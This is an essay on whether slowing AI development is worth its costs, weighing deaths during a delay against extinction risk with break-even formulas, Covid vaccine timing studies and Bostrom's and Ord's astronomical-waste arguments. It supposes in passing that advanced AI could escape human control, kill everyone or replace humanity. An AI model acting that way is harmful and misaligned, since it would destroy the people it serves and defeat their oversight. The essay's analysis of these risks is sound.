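# Temporary delay and permanent loss in the case for slowing AI

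## What a slowdown postpones and what it destroys

Artificial intelligence more capable than people at most intellectual work could greatly speed up medicine and science. It could also slip out of human control and kill everyone. If governments or companies slow or pause its development, the technology and its benefits will arrive later than they otherwise would, but researchers will have more time to make it safe. People who favour slowing down often argue that the losses from a delay stop growing when it ends, whereas human extinction is permanent. Their critics reply that many people die every year, and that those who die during a delay never receive the benefits.

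Suppose that AI would produce a cure for a disease in year 5, and that a slowdown moves the cure to year 10. If 1,000 patients are alive in year 5 and one in ten of those still living dies each year, about 590 will be alive in year 10. They get the cure five years late, and the other 410 or so die without it. A patient who died in year 3 loses nothing through the slowdown, because the cure would have come too late either way.

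The cure is a postponed benefit for the 590 survivors and a permanent loss for the other 410. A postponed benefit still reaches the same people, only later, while a permanent loss is a good that a given person, or everyone, will never have because of a choice. The survivors also spend five more years ill, and some may reach year 10 with damage that the cure cannot repair.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that the father died in 2006 and that the cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. Out of a hundred patients, the older treatment would have saved 50 and the newer one about 95, so for about 45 of them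 the date of the discovery decided whether they lived. Amodei says the experience taught him urgency, though he now also wants AI companies to slow down.

### Three kinds of cost

A slowdown would merely postpone some of AI's benefits. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects AI to bring greater prosperity and a wider choice of products as well as faster medical progress. A person who becomes rich in 2040 instead of 2035 is poorer for five years but still becomes rich.

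Other goods are lost forever to particular people, even if the slowdown later ends. The clearest case is someone who dies before a benefit arrives, but people can also lose the chance to benefit while still alive. For example, a fertility treatment that arrives when a woman is 60 comes too late for her.

The remaining kind of loss falls on everyone and occurs when a choice changes the final outcome as well as its date. The worst such outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. Either speed or delay could cause a loss this large. Moving too fast might produce an AI that kills everybody, while a slowdown might become a ban that no later generation lifts, permanently denying humanity the benefits of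 advanced AI. A comparison that counts this kind of loss only against speed, and treats the benefits lost to delay as merely postponed, assumes from the start that slowing down is better.

A five-year delay in AI need not delay a cure by five years, because ordinary research might find it sooner. If it did so in year 7, the slowdown would lead to 190 deaths among the thousand patients instead of 410. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this possibility in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They want to end the race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and they point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI as work that can continue without it. They also recommend preserving the brains of dying people until medicine can revive them. If this worked, it would turn a permanent loss into a postponed benefit. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person,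 so this part of their case is a hope about future technology, much like the hope that superintelligence will cure ageing.

### Temporary for whom

Ten years is about 0.2% of recorded history, and getting cures a decade late will make little difference to a civilisation a thousand years later. But most people who are 90 when the delay begins will die before those cures arrive.

The hazard rate measures this difference. It is the chance per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a death rate of 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At 0.07 percent, about seven in every thousand of them would die during a ten-year delay. If people aged 90 had a one in five chance of dying each year, only about 11 in a hundred would survive the same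 delay. The true figure is probably lower, since the hazard keeps rising with age. Calling a delay "temporary" without saying for whom either averages over these two groups or ignores one of them.

The arithmetic depends on a moral choice about who counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, even if our choices decide whether they exist. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that any action that much affects the future will also change which children parents conceive, so a world that slows AI and one that doesn't would soon contain different people. Hardly anyone born a century from now would exist under both policies. In practice, a person-affecting count therefore includes only people alive today and those born very soon.

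Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to that restriction, and part of his objection holds even for someone who cares only about the living. Many living people want humanity to continue after them, and a calculation that measures their interests by the length and quality of their own lives omits that wish. Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and he would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This matters for any argument that weighs one person's permanent loss against another's risk, because the young and healthy would be taking the risk for a cure they may not need for decades.

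Nobody knows how either policy would turn out, so both sides reason with expected value, multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the example of the thousand patients, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an AI launched in year 5 kills everyone. Then the 410 patients who die while waiting lose a 70 percent chance of a cure, and the expected number whom the delay deprives of a cure falls to 287. With a 5 percent chance of disaster, it is about 390. With certain disaster, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it is zero. They write that delay would mean lost lives, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". A higher estimate of AI's danger therefore affects the comparison twice, by raising the expected harm that a delay might prevent and by lowering the expected number of lives lost to the delay.

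By the same arithmetic, two people can agree on every fact and still want different policies. A patient with the disease who cares only about living to receive the cure has a 59 percent chance of surviving the five-year wait. For that patient, the slowdown is worthwhile only if an immediate launch carries more than a 41 percent risk of killing everyone, and even then the wait must remove most of that risk. A healthy 20-year-old has about a third of a one percent chance of dying over the same five years, and could reasonably welcome the slowdown even if the launch risk were one percent.

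### The asymmetry argument

In 2026 groups such as the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, are calling for delay (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Amodei makes a milder case for slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Barnett argues for speed. So does Newton, who asks in a trade-press piece, *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (2026), why medicine should wait because of speculation. Bostrom, long a leading writer on existential risk, now compares superintelligence, from the standpoint of people alive today, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

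The argument that the first camp most often relies on has four premises.

1. A delay costs only what the interval contains.
2. Extinction costs everything that would have come after it.
3. A delay lowers the probability of extinction.
4. People can end a delay when they choose, and nobody can end an extinction.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not determine how long a delay is worth accepting. That depends on the break-even risk reduction, which is how much a delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to make up for the harm it does. Barnett, who rejects most of the argument, would still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Someone who takes the impersonal view and expects a vast future population would accept both, because the second premise then makes extinction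 so great a loss that almost any reduction in risk outweighs a decade of delay. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the break-even figure, which does not follow from the fact that extinction is irreversible.

The first premise is false for anyone who dies during the interval but would have lived beyond it without the slowdown. A patient who dies in year 7 loses the three years up to year 10 and every year they would have lived after that. If advanced AI could halt ageing, as Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to do, those later years might run to centuries, and almost all of the loss from a short delay would fall after the interval. The premise is more plausible for humanity as a whole, but it still fails if the delay allows a war or an engineered plague that a more advanced AI would have helped to prevent.

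Extinction destroys "everything" only if the people who would have lived afterwards count. Bostrom observed in *Astronomical Waste* that if they do not, and if nobody now alive will live to enjoy a far richer future, then sudden extinction takes an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. That is a huge disaster, but he put it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Barnett gives a different reason to doubt that extinction would destroy everything. He argues that an asteroid would leave a dead planet, while an AI that destroyed humanity might go on to build its own civilisation, which would make it a "catastrophe of replacement". He does not play down the deaths of eight billion people. His objection succeeds only if lives in that civilisation would have value, and nobody has shown whether they would.

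Whether a delay lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time and when they get it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models reveal a great deal, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett doubts that a delay would help much at any time. He says aeroplanes, elevators and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and corrected the faults that appeared, and that a halt would interrupt this process. His history is sound, but in each of these cases people were left to learn from the failures. The same would be true of AI only if humanity survives the first grave failure of an advanced system. The third premise would fail in a worse way if a slowdown among careful developers gave careless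 ones the lead, because the delay would then raise the risk.

The remaining claim is that people can end a delay. Bostrom's list of the dangers of a pause includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Katja Grace, a researcher who wants dangerous AI development stopped, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Her reply is persuasive so long as those generations remain free to change their minds, but a worldwide ban with a police apparatus strong enough to enforce it might not leave them that freedom.

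## How many deaths a delay can cost

A delay can cause at most as many deaths as occur from all causes while it lasts. It would cause that many only if AI could end all death from the day it launched. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Recent UN figures are slightly higher. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on UN projections, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for 2026 and a world population of 8.3 billion, which comes to 64 million deaths.

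About 0.75 percent of the people alive die each year. This crude rate will rise as the population ages, even if medicine gets no worse, because an older population has more deaths per thousand than a younger one with the same mortality at each age (Our World in Data, *Death rate*, 2024). In the UN's yearly series, reprinted by Statistics Times (2025), deaths rise from 64.6 million in 2027 to 74.9 million in 2036. The table compares Bostrom's constant rate with the UN projections for a delay that begins in 2027.

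| Delay | Deaths at 170,000 a day | Share of people alive | Deaths in UN projections | Share of people alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75% | 65 million | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.7% | 334 million | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.5% | 696 million | 8.3% |

The UN totals include the deaths of some children born after the delay begins. INED's rates imply about 3.4 million infant deaths a year, so excluding them lowers the ten-year total by roughly 30 million. The result is closer to Bostrom's figure. The simpler rate of 0.75 percent a year is accurate enough for what follows.

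If every life counts equally, these shares are also how much each delay must reduce extinction risk to break even. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 83 million lives in expectation. A one-year delay that causes 62 million deaths must therefore lower the probability by about 0.75 points, a five-year delay by 3.7 points, and a ten-year delay by 7.5 points.

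The exact requirement is a little smaller, because people who die waiting lose nothing if AI would have killed them anyway. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *D* the length of the delay in years, *q* the risk of extinction from launching now and *p* the risk from launching after the delay. An immediate launch kills a share *q* of humanity in expectation. If people wait, a share *mD* dies during the delay, and the launch then kills a share *p* of the rest, which makes *mD* + *p*(1 − *mD*) in all. Waiting costs fewer lives when

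*q* − *p* > *mD*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that launching now carries a 10 percent risk. A five-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 6.5 percent, and a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk to 2.7 percent. If the risk starts at only 5 percent, a ten-year delay causes more deaths than it prevents, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. This calculation agrees with Barnett, who would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk by ten percentage points but reject a ten-year delay that reduced it by one.

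The calculation gives equal weight to a death from disease during the delay and a death caused by AI. Some people who favour regulation object that the disease kills the patient, and that a government that slows research has only failed to prevent the death. Their opponents compare such a government to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The distinction between killing and failing to prevent a death matters for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't change the outcome for the patient. Someone who gives it weight can count the two kinds of death differently. If a death caused by AI counts as twice as bad as a death from disease, the break-even figure falls by half, to a little under 0.4 points per year.

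### Deaths that AI would not prevent

A successful AI would not end all deaths on its first day, and perhaps not ever. To allow for this, let *s* be the share of deaths that its treatments would eventually prevent, and *E* the number of years by which a slowdown makes those treatments arrive later. The break-even risk reduction is then roughly

0.75 percentage points × *s* × *E*.

Cancers caused 18 percent of the world's deaths in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally*. If AI cured every cancer and did nothing else for health, a five-year delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points instead of 3.7. If ordinary research found the same cures in the meantime, so that patients got them only two years late, the figure would drop below 0.3.

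A delay in launching AI usually delays its treatments by the same amount, however long trials and manufacturing take, so subtracting those years is usually a mistake. Suppose the treatments take ten years to reach patients whenever AI arrives. Launching AI at the start of 2032 instead of 2027 would move their arrival from 2037 to 2042, so the deaths due to the delay would be those from 2037 through 2041. The UN projects 394 million deaths in those years, more than in the five years from 2027, although many will be of people who are now young or not yet born.

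Slow trials and factories reduce the deaths from a delay only if people can use the extra time to speed them up. A country could train nurses, build drug factories and simplify its approval rules while AI development was paused, then distribute the treatments faster once they existed. *E* would then be smaller than *D*. But a government that expected no new treatments for years might well spend its money elsewhere.

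Bostrom expects the AI systems that come shortly before superintelligence to reduce death rates only slowly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Covid-19 vaccines are about the fastest example so far. Health workers gave the first dose outside a trial 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome, based on the dates in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024). A year after that first dose, about 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with fewer than 4 percent in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

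Treatments for ageing would probably take longer. The vaccine trials finished quickly because many volunteers were exposed to the virus within months. To show that a drug makes 60-year-olds live longer, researchers would have to follow them for many years, unless regulators accepted earlier evidence, such as blood test results. Using AI to design the drug faster would not shorten that wait. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough that few trials were needed, but regulators and patients would still have to trust the prediction.

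Medicine could also improve greatly without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year postponement would then carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now, since five years at today's rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it equal nine and a half years at today's rate. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but he gives no probability for it. This is a serious gap, because few other assumptions could make a long delay so much less deadly for people now alive.

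### Illness, poverty and very long lives

A count of deaths leaves out everyone who survives the delay in worse conditions than AI would have given them, such as pain, poverty or caring for a sick parent. If AI would make each year of life 10 percent better for the average person, a year's delay deprives the average survivor of the equivalent of a tenth of a year of life. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, so this loss is 0.25 percent of what they would lose to extinction. Including it raises the break-even figure from 0.75 to about one percentage point per year of delay.

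Counting years of life instead of deaths might seem to make the case against delay much stronger. Bostrom estimates that if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If each of the 310 million people who die during a five-year delay lost that many years, the total would be about 434 billion years of life.

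But extinction would take the same long lives from all 8.3 billion people, a loss of about 11.6 trillion years, and 434 billion years is 3.7 percent of that. The ratio is the same as before because both totals assume 1,400 years per person, and it would not change if successful AI gave people 200 years or 10,000. Longer lives do make the allowance for illness and poverty a smaller share of each life, since a tenth of a year is 0.25 percent of 40 years but only 0.007 percent of 1,400.

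The ratio changes if AI saves people from particular diseases without slowing their ageing. Most people who die are old and would soon die of something else. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues note in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* that people in Western countries who have reached the average age at death can expect to live about 9 to 12 more years. If each person who dies during the delay loses ten years of life and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the break-even figure falls to a quarter of 0.75, or about 0.2 percentage points per year. It may fall further as populations age. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older by the late 2050s, compared with 17 percent in 1995.

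The full figure of 0.75 applies only if AI prevents almost all deaths and keeps the people it saves alive for about as long as everyone else. A cure for ageing would do both, but better drugs for heart disease would do neither, so a delay that held back only such drugs would be much easier to justify.

### What the timing of a vaccine was worth

Researchers have tried to measure how many lives Covid-19 vaccines saved and how many more they would have saved by arriving earlier. Watson and colleagues estimate that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths from December 2020 to December 2021, but Ioannidis and colleagues estimate 2.5 million for the whole period up to October 2024. At 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, the higher estimate equals nearly four months of deaths and the lower one about two weeks.

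Watson's team fitted a model of Covid transmission to the death toll in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China. This let them estimate how fast the virus would have spread at each point in the epidemic if nobody had been immune. They then simulated the same epidemics without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they relied mainly on excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) and used modelled estimates where no records existed. They estimated 19.8 million additional deaths this way, and 14.4 million using officially reported Covid deaths.

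The model's weak point is its assumption that people would have mixed just as freely without vaccines. Britain lifted its restrictions in 2021 because it had vaccinated most adults. In the model, people in an unvaccinated Britain behave the same way, and a great many of them die. A real government would probably have reimposed restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home regardless. Watson and colleagues made no adjustment for this because they thought the response too hard to predict. Their result is therefore closer to the number of lives vaccines would have saved if countries had been going to reopen with or without them.

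Ioannidis's team estimated the lives saved in each population group instead of simulating an epidemic. They divided the world's population by age and separated old people in care homes from those living in the community. For each group, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of infections that kill and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. Varying one assumption at a time gave a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million lives saved, and varying two together widened it to 1.0 to 6.0 million.

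Only about 1.1 million of the 2.5 million lives that Ioannidis and colleagues estimate were saved before the Omicron variant, which is roughly the year that Watson's team studied. For that year, Watson's estimate is 13 times as large if it is based on reported deaths and 18 times as large if it is based on excess deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute the gap to Watson's model overstating how deadly the virus was, especially among the old, and how well the vaccines worked. Their own total depends heavily on the assumption that, without vaccines, only 20 percent of the people at issue would have caught the virus by November 2021. That is reasonable if countries would have remained cautious, but too low if they would have reopened. Their method also leaves out the protection that vaccinated people give to others, but this explains little of the gap, since Watson's team attribute 79 percent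 of the lives saved to the vaccines directly protecting the people who received them.

The most useful study of the value of timing is by Barnsley and colleagues, who used an extended version of Watson's model. They estimated that starting vaccination 232 days earlier, 100 days after the genome was published, would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 for each day of delay. The estimate rose to 11 million with more factories and stronger health systems. It fell to 5.8 million if countries used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, because part of the benefit was then greater freedom rather than fewer deaths.

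These numbers depend on the assumptions of Watson's model. If they are too high by the same factor of 18, the 232 days account for about half a million deaths, or 2,000 a day. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* uses a different method and suggests that timing mattered a great deal for Brazilians over 60. It predicts their deaths from their vaccination rate and from deaths among younger adults, most of whom were vaccinated later. It estimates that vaccination saved 58,000 lives in the first seven months, and that an earlier start would have saved another 47,000.

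Even the lowest of these estimates makes the vaccines a great success and a delay of several months a disaster for many families. But the researchers knew the disease, the vaccine and the number of doses, and still disagreed by a factor of more than ten about how many lives were saved. Nobody knows any of the corresponding facts about the medicine that a superintelligence might produce. The figure of 310 million deaths from a five-year delay is an upper limit, and the true number could be a small fraction of it.

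### How much risk five years would remove

People disagree at least as widely about the benefits of a pause. Some supporters think a well-timed five-year pause could cut the risk by half or more, because researchers would finish far more safety work before the launch. Others expect it to remove at least ten percentage points of risk. Opponents doubt that even a long, well-timed delay would make more than a tiny difference. One opponent would reject a five-year delay that removed a thousandth of a percentage point, but would seriously consider campaigning for one that removed ten points. Most supporters would probably say the same. But the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and the break-even figure of 3.7 points lies between them, so agreeing on both cases does little to settle whether a pause is worthwhile.

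Some of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the starting risk. If AI would prevent every death, a five-year pause must reduce the risk of AI killing everyone by about 3.5 percentage points to make up for the deaths during the delay. A pause that halves the risk does this only if the risk starts above about 7 percent. It would remove ten points from a 20 percent risk but only 2.5 from a 5 percent risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent will reject the pause even if they expect safety research to eliminate the risk, because there are only two points to remove.

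Supporters and opponents of slowing AI also disagree about how bad a year of delay is. One supporter would accept about 0.1 percentage points of additional existential risk to avoid a year's delay, mostly for fear that a war or pandemic during that year would leave AI in less careful hands. If the deaths during that year were the only concern, this supporter would accept just 0.002 points, hundreds of times less than 0.75. The main reason for accepting so little is concern for future generations. An opponent thinks that most people's values imply a figure closer to one point, and argues that societies spend vastly more on medicine than on preventing extinction. The supporter answers that societies also spend very little on research into ageing, and that people mind the death of a child much more than the death of someone who has had a long, healthy life.

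Spending is poor evidence for either of them. People pay for treatments that work, and nobody can yet buy a cure for ageing or a measured reduction in the risk from AI. The supporter's remark about children is harder to dismiss, because many people think it is worse to die at 8 than at 88. On that view, the deaths during a delay, mostly of old people, count for less than an equal number of deaths from extinction, which would kill every child alive.

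A pause might be worthwhile even if it didn't make AI any safer, because it would postpone the catastrophe. If AI is going to kill everyone in ten years, a five-year pause gives people 15 years instead of ten. Suppose the risk is 20 percent with or without the pause. The pause then gives each person an average of one extra year, which is a fifth of five years. If a successful AI would let people live for 1,400 years, people would lose an average of about 42 years each through deaths during the pause, far more than the one year gained. If it would give the people it saves only another ten years each, the average loss would be about four months, and the pause would be worthwhile.

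## Delay and extinction when future generations count

The break-even figure of about 0.75 percentage points per year of delay is based only on people alive today. On an impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who would have come later. But a delay seems to prevent some lives too. If humanity begins to settle the galaxy a year late, the people who could have lived there during that year will never exist.

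### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people, and fuel burned before anyone arrives can't be recovered. The paper assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

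People who doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious can use his lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then more than ten trillion lives per second, over a thousand times the Earth's present population.

These lives have not begun, so their loss differs in kind from the death of a patient waiting for a cure. Bostrom assumes that they would be worth living and that the world is better for containing more of them. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would agree, and so seems bound to want the fastest possible progress, since bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

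Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because extinction would eliminate all the value of the future. Suppose a settled civilisation would produce the same amount of value every year until a fixed date *T* years away. A delay of *D* years loses *D*/*T* of the total. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves one hundredth of the total in expectation. The two are equal when *D* is one hundredth of *T*, so if the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years, since galaxies last for billions of years.

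Again let *q* be the risk from launching AI now and *p* the risk from launching after the delay. Waiting is better when

*q* − *p* > (*D*/*T*)(1 − *p*).

This is the earlier condition for people alive today, with 1/*T* in place of the share of people who die each year. That share was 0.75 percent, which equals 1/*T* when *T* is about 133 years. Counting only people alive today therefore gives the same answer as counting everyone and expecting the future to last 133 years.

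| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Break-even risk reduction for a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.05 points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.0005 points |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000005 points |

The argument holds even if humanity's future is much shorter than a billion years. A typical species lasts about one million years, and ours is roughly 300,000 years old. Someone who counts future people fully can reject a five-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point only if they expect humanity to last less than another 500,000 years. That expectation is not absurd, because *T* is the average length of the future once humanity has survived the arrival of AI, and war or engineered disease might still end it early.

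Bostrom's conclusion holds not only for strict utilitarianism but for any view on which the value of separate lives adds up and the future is not heavily discounted, even if only part of what matters adds up in this way. A person-affecting utilitarian has a harder choice. Bostrom argues that if there is even a one percent chance that people now alive will live long enough to share in the settlement of space, they have an enormous stake in humanity's survival. But they benefit only if they live to see it, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

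On the impersonal view, the same arithmetic can count against a slowdown. If a five-year pause raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would do as much harm as a million-year delay. The case for a slowdown therefore depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers that risk, and its length hardly matters. Someone who can't tell which way the risk would move can't use the billions of years at stake to decide whether to support a slowdown.

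### The shape of the future

Bostrom's fraction *D*/*T* treats every future year as equally good. The philosopher Toby Ord drops that assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve whose height at each moment is the value humanity is producing then. For a utilitarian, this might be people's total happiness minus their total suffering. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Extinction ends the curve, while a delay shifts the rest of it to the right and fills the gap at today's height.

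Suppose that humanity produces one unit of value a year now and will produce 100 a year by the end, and that the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the last usable star burns out. A one-year delay adds a year worth one unit at the beginning and pushes a year worth 100 off the end. Everything in between still happens, only a year later. The delay costs 99 units or, in Ord's notation,

(*v*_τ − *v*₀) × *D*,

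where *v*₀ is the value of a year now and *v*_τ the value of a year at the end.

The length of the future does not appear in this formula, so the loss from the delay is 99 units whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches greater heights. The loss from extinction is the average height multiplied by the length, so it is a thousand times greater in the longer future. This difference supports the asymmetry argument better than the claim that delay is temporary, because the effect of a delay may last forever.

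Ord applies this to a species that will last a million years and spend most of that time near its peak. Making all progress happen one year sooner is then worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be much easier, because moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. Advanced AI could produce far more than a year's progress in a year, so an AI company might dispute this comparison of effort. But even a hundred-year advance would be worth only as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in ten thousand.

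How long a delay affects the world depends on whether growth ever stops. If civilisation eventually learns and builds nearly everything possible, its growth will reach a plateau. A delay means reaching that plateau later, but each year after that is as good as it would have been without the delay, so the whole loss occurs before then.

If growth never stops, a delayed civilisation never catches up with where it would have been. Suppose a civilisation starts from almost nothing and adds one unit to its yearly value each year for a million years. A one-year delay makes every later year one unit worse, for a total loss of a million units. The average year is worth half a million units, so the loss is two parts in a million of the total value. A civilisation spreading through space in all directions might grow with the cube of time, and would then lose four parts in a million. Steady or even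 cubic growth therefore changes Bostrom's fraction by only a small factor.

If value instead grows exponentially, by 2 percent a year until the end, a one-year delay makes every later year about 2 percent worse. It therefore loses about 2 percent of the value of the entire future, however long that future is. To make up for this, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points, which is more than the 0.75 points needed when only the living count. A five-year delay would have to lower it by about nine points. Economists are used to growth curves of this kind, and for someone who expects such growth to continue to the end of history, hurrying to develop AI makes sense even if they don't discount the future at all.

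Growth at that rate can't last long. After 10,000 years, humanity would be producing 10⁸⁶ times as much value as today, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Ord also doubts that value has grown exponentially. Incomes have, but each additional dollar does less for a person who is already rich. If growth slows after a few thousand years and value then stays level for a million years, the result is again close to *D*/*T*.

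A determined supporter of speed could answer that physics might allow endless exponential growth. Even if the probability is tiny, such futures would be so large that they contain most of the expected value, and a delay would lose a great deal of that value. No generally accepted rule excludes this kind of reasoning. But anyone who follows it has to base the whole decision on the least likely and most extravagant possibilities, and haste would destroy some of those futures.

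Ord distinguishes a delay from a permanent slow-down, in which humanity forever takes 101 years to do what it could have done in 100. Humanity would fall further and further behind, so the loss would grow with the length of the future. But he thinks many events that seem to change the pace of history only change when things happen. Farming began independently in at least five places, so if one group had failed to invent it, the others still would have. Since several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, a slowdown is also more likely to change when AI advances happen than the long-run pace of history, unless the slowdown becomes permanent.

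### An end date that moves with progress

Everything so far assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord asks what happens if progress brings the end closer. Suppose scientists will one day discover a technology that inevitably kills everyone soon afterwards. Delaying all progress by a year also delays that discovery by a year. Humanity lives through the same history and gets one more year at today's level, so in the earlier example the delay gains one unit instead of losing 99.

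Ord compares faster progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

An asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would come at the same time however fast science advanced, but nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy could come sooner if civilisation developed faster. Historical evidence that progress has made lives longer and richer doesn't show which kind of ending to expect. Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. He thinks its supporters have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever. He likens such models to a Ponzi scheme in which each year receives benefits borrowed from the next, and the debt never comes due because there is always another year.

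A delay could lose far more than it could gain. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the end moves with progress, in which case a one-year delay gains one unit, and a 10 percent chance that the end is fixed, in which case the delay loses 99 units. The average result is a loss of nine units. The delay breaks even only if the chance of a moving end is 99 percent. So a person who expects the future to become far better than the present should expect a delay of all progress to do more harm than good, unless they are almost certain that progress will bring about the end.

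During a slowdown of AI, however, researchers could still study how to control it, and governments could still write laws and negotiate treaties. Ord calls this differential progress, in which some kinds of progress move ahead of others. If safety research catches up during a five-year pause and prevents extinction, the pause adds all of humanity's later history, perhaps a million years. Compared with that, both the 99 units and the one unit are negligible. But a pause would not provide this benefit if nobody did the research.

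### Galaxies moving out of reach

Delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space carries them away too quickly for a spacecraft launched later to catch them. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rounds this to one part in five billion and argues that the proportion is what matters.

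A five-year delay loses only about a billionth of what humanity could ever reach, and lowering the risk of extinction by one ten-millionth of a percentage point would make up for it. The loss sounds much worse in absolute numbers. The reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies, and three or four of them move out of reach each year, which is thousands of stars every second. Yet humanity could wait 50 million years and lose only one percent. A civilisation that used some of the wait to build slightly faster ships could easily reach more than if it had left immediately.

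The loss of these galaxies is permanent, but it matters far less than the delay of many benefits. A five-year wait for cheap clean water does more harm than the loss of 18 galaxies that nobody could reach for many millions of years.

The loss could be greater if other civilisations are also expanding. If they start out about a billion light years apart and travel at close to the speed of light, each year of delay would let the neighbours take about one part in 300 million of what humanity could have settled. That is still very little, and the galaxies would still be inhabited. Whether that counts as a loss depends on how much the lives of beings unlike us are worth.

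### Whether AI successors could carry value on

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. The AI civilisation that Barnett imagines replacing humanity might itself be intelligent life from Earth.

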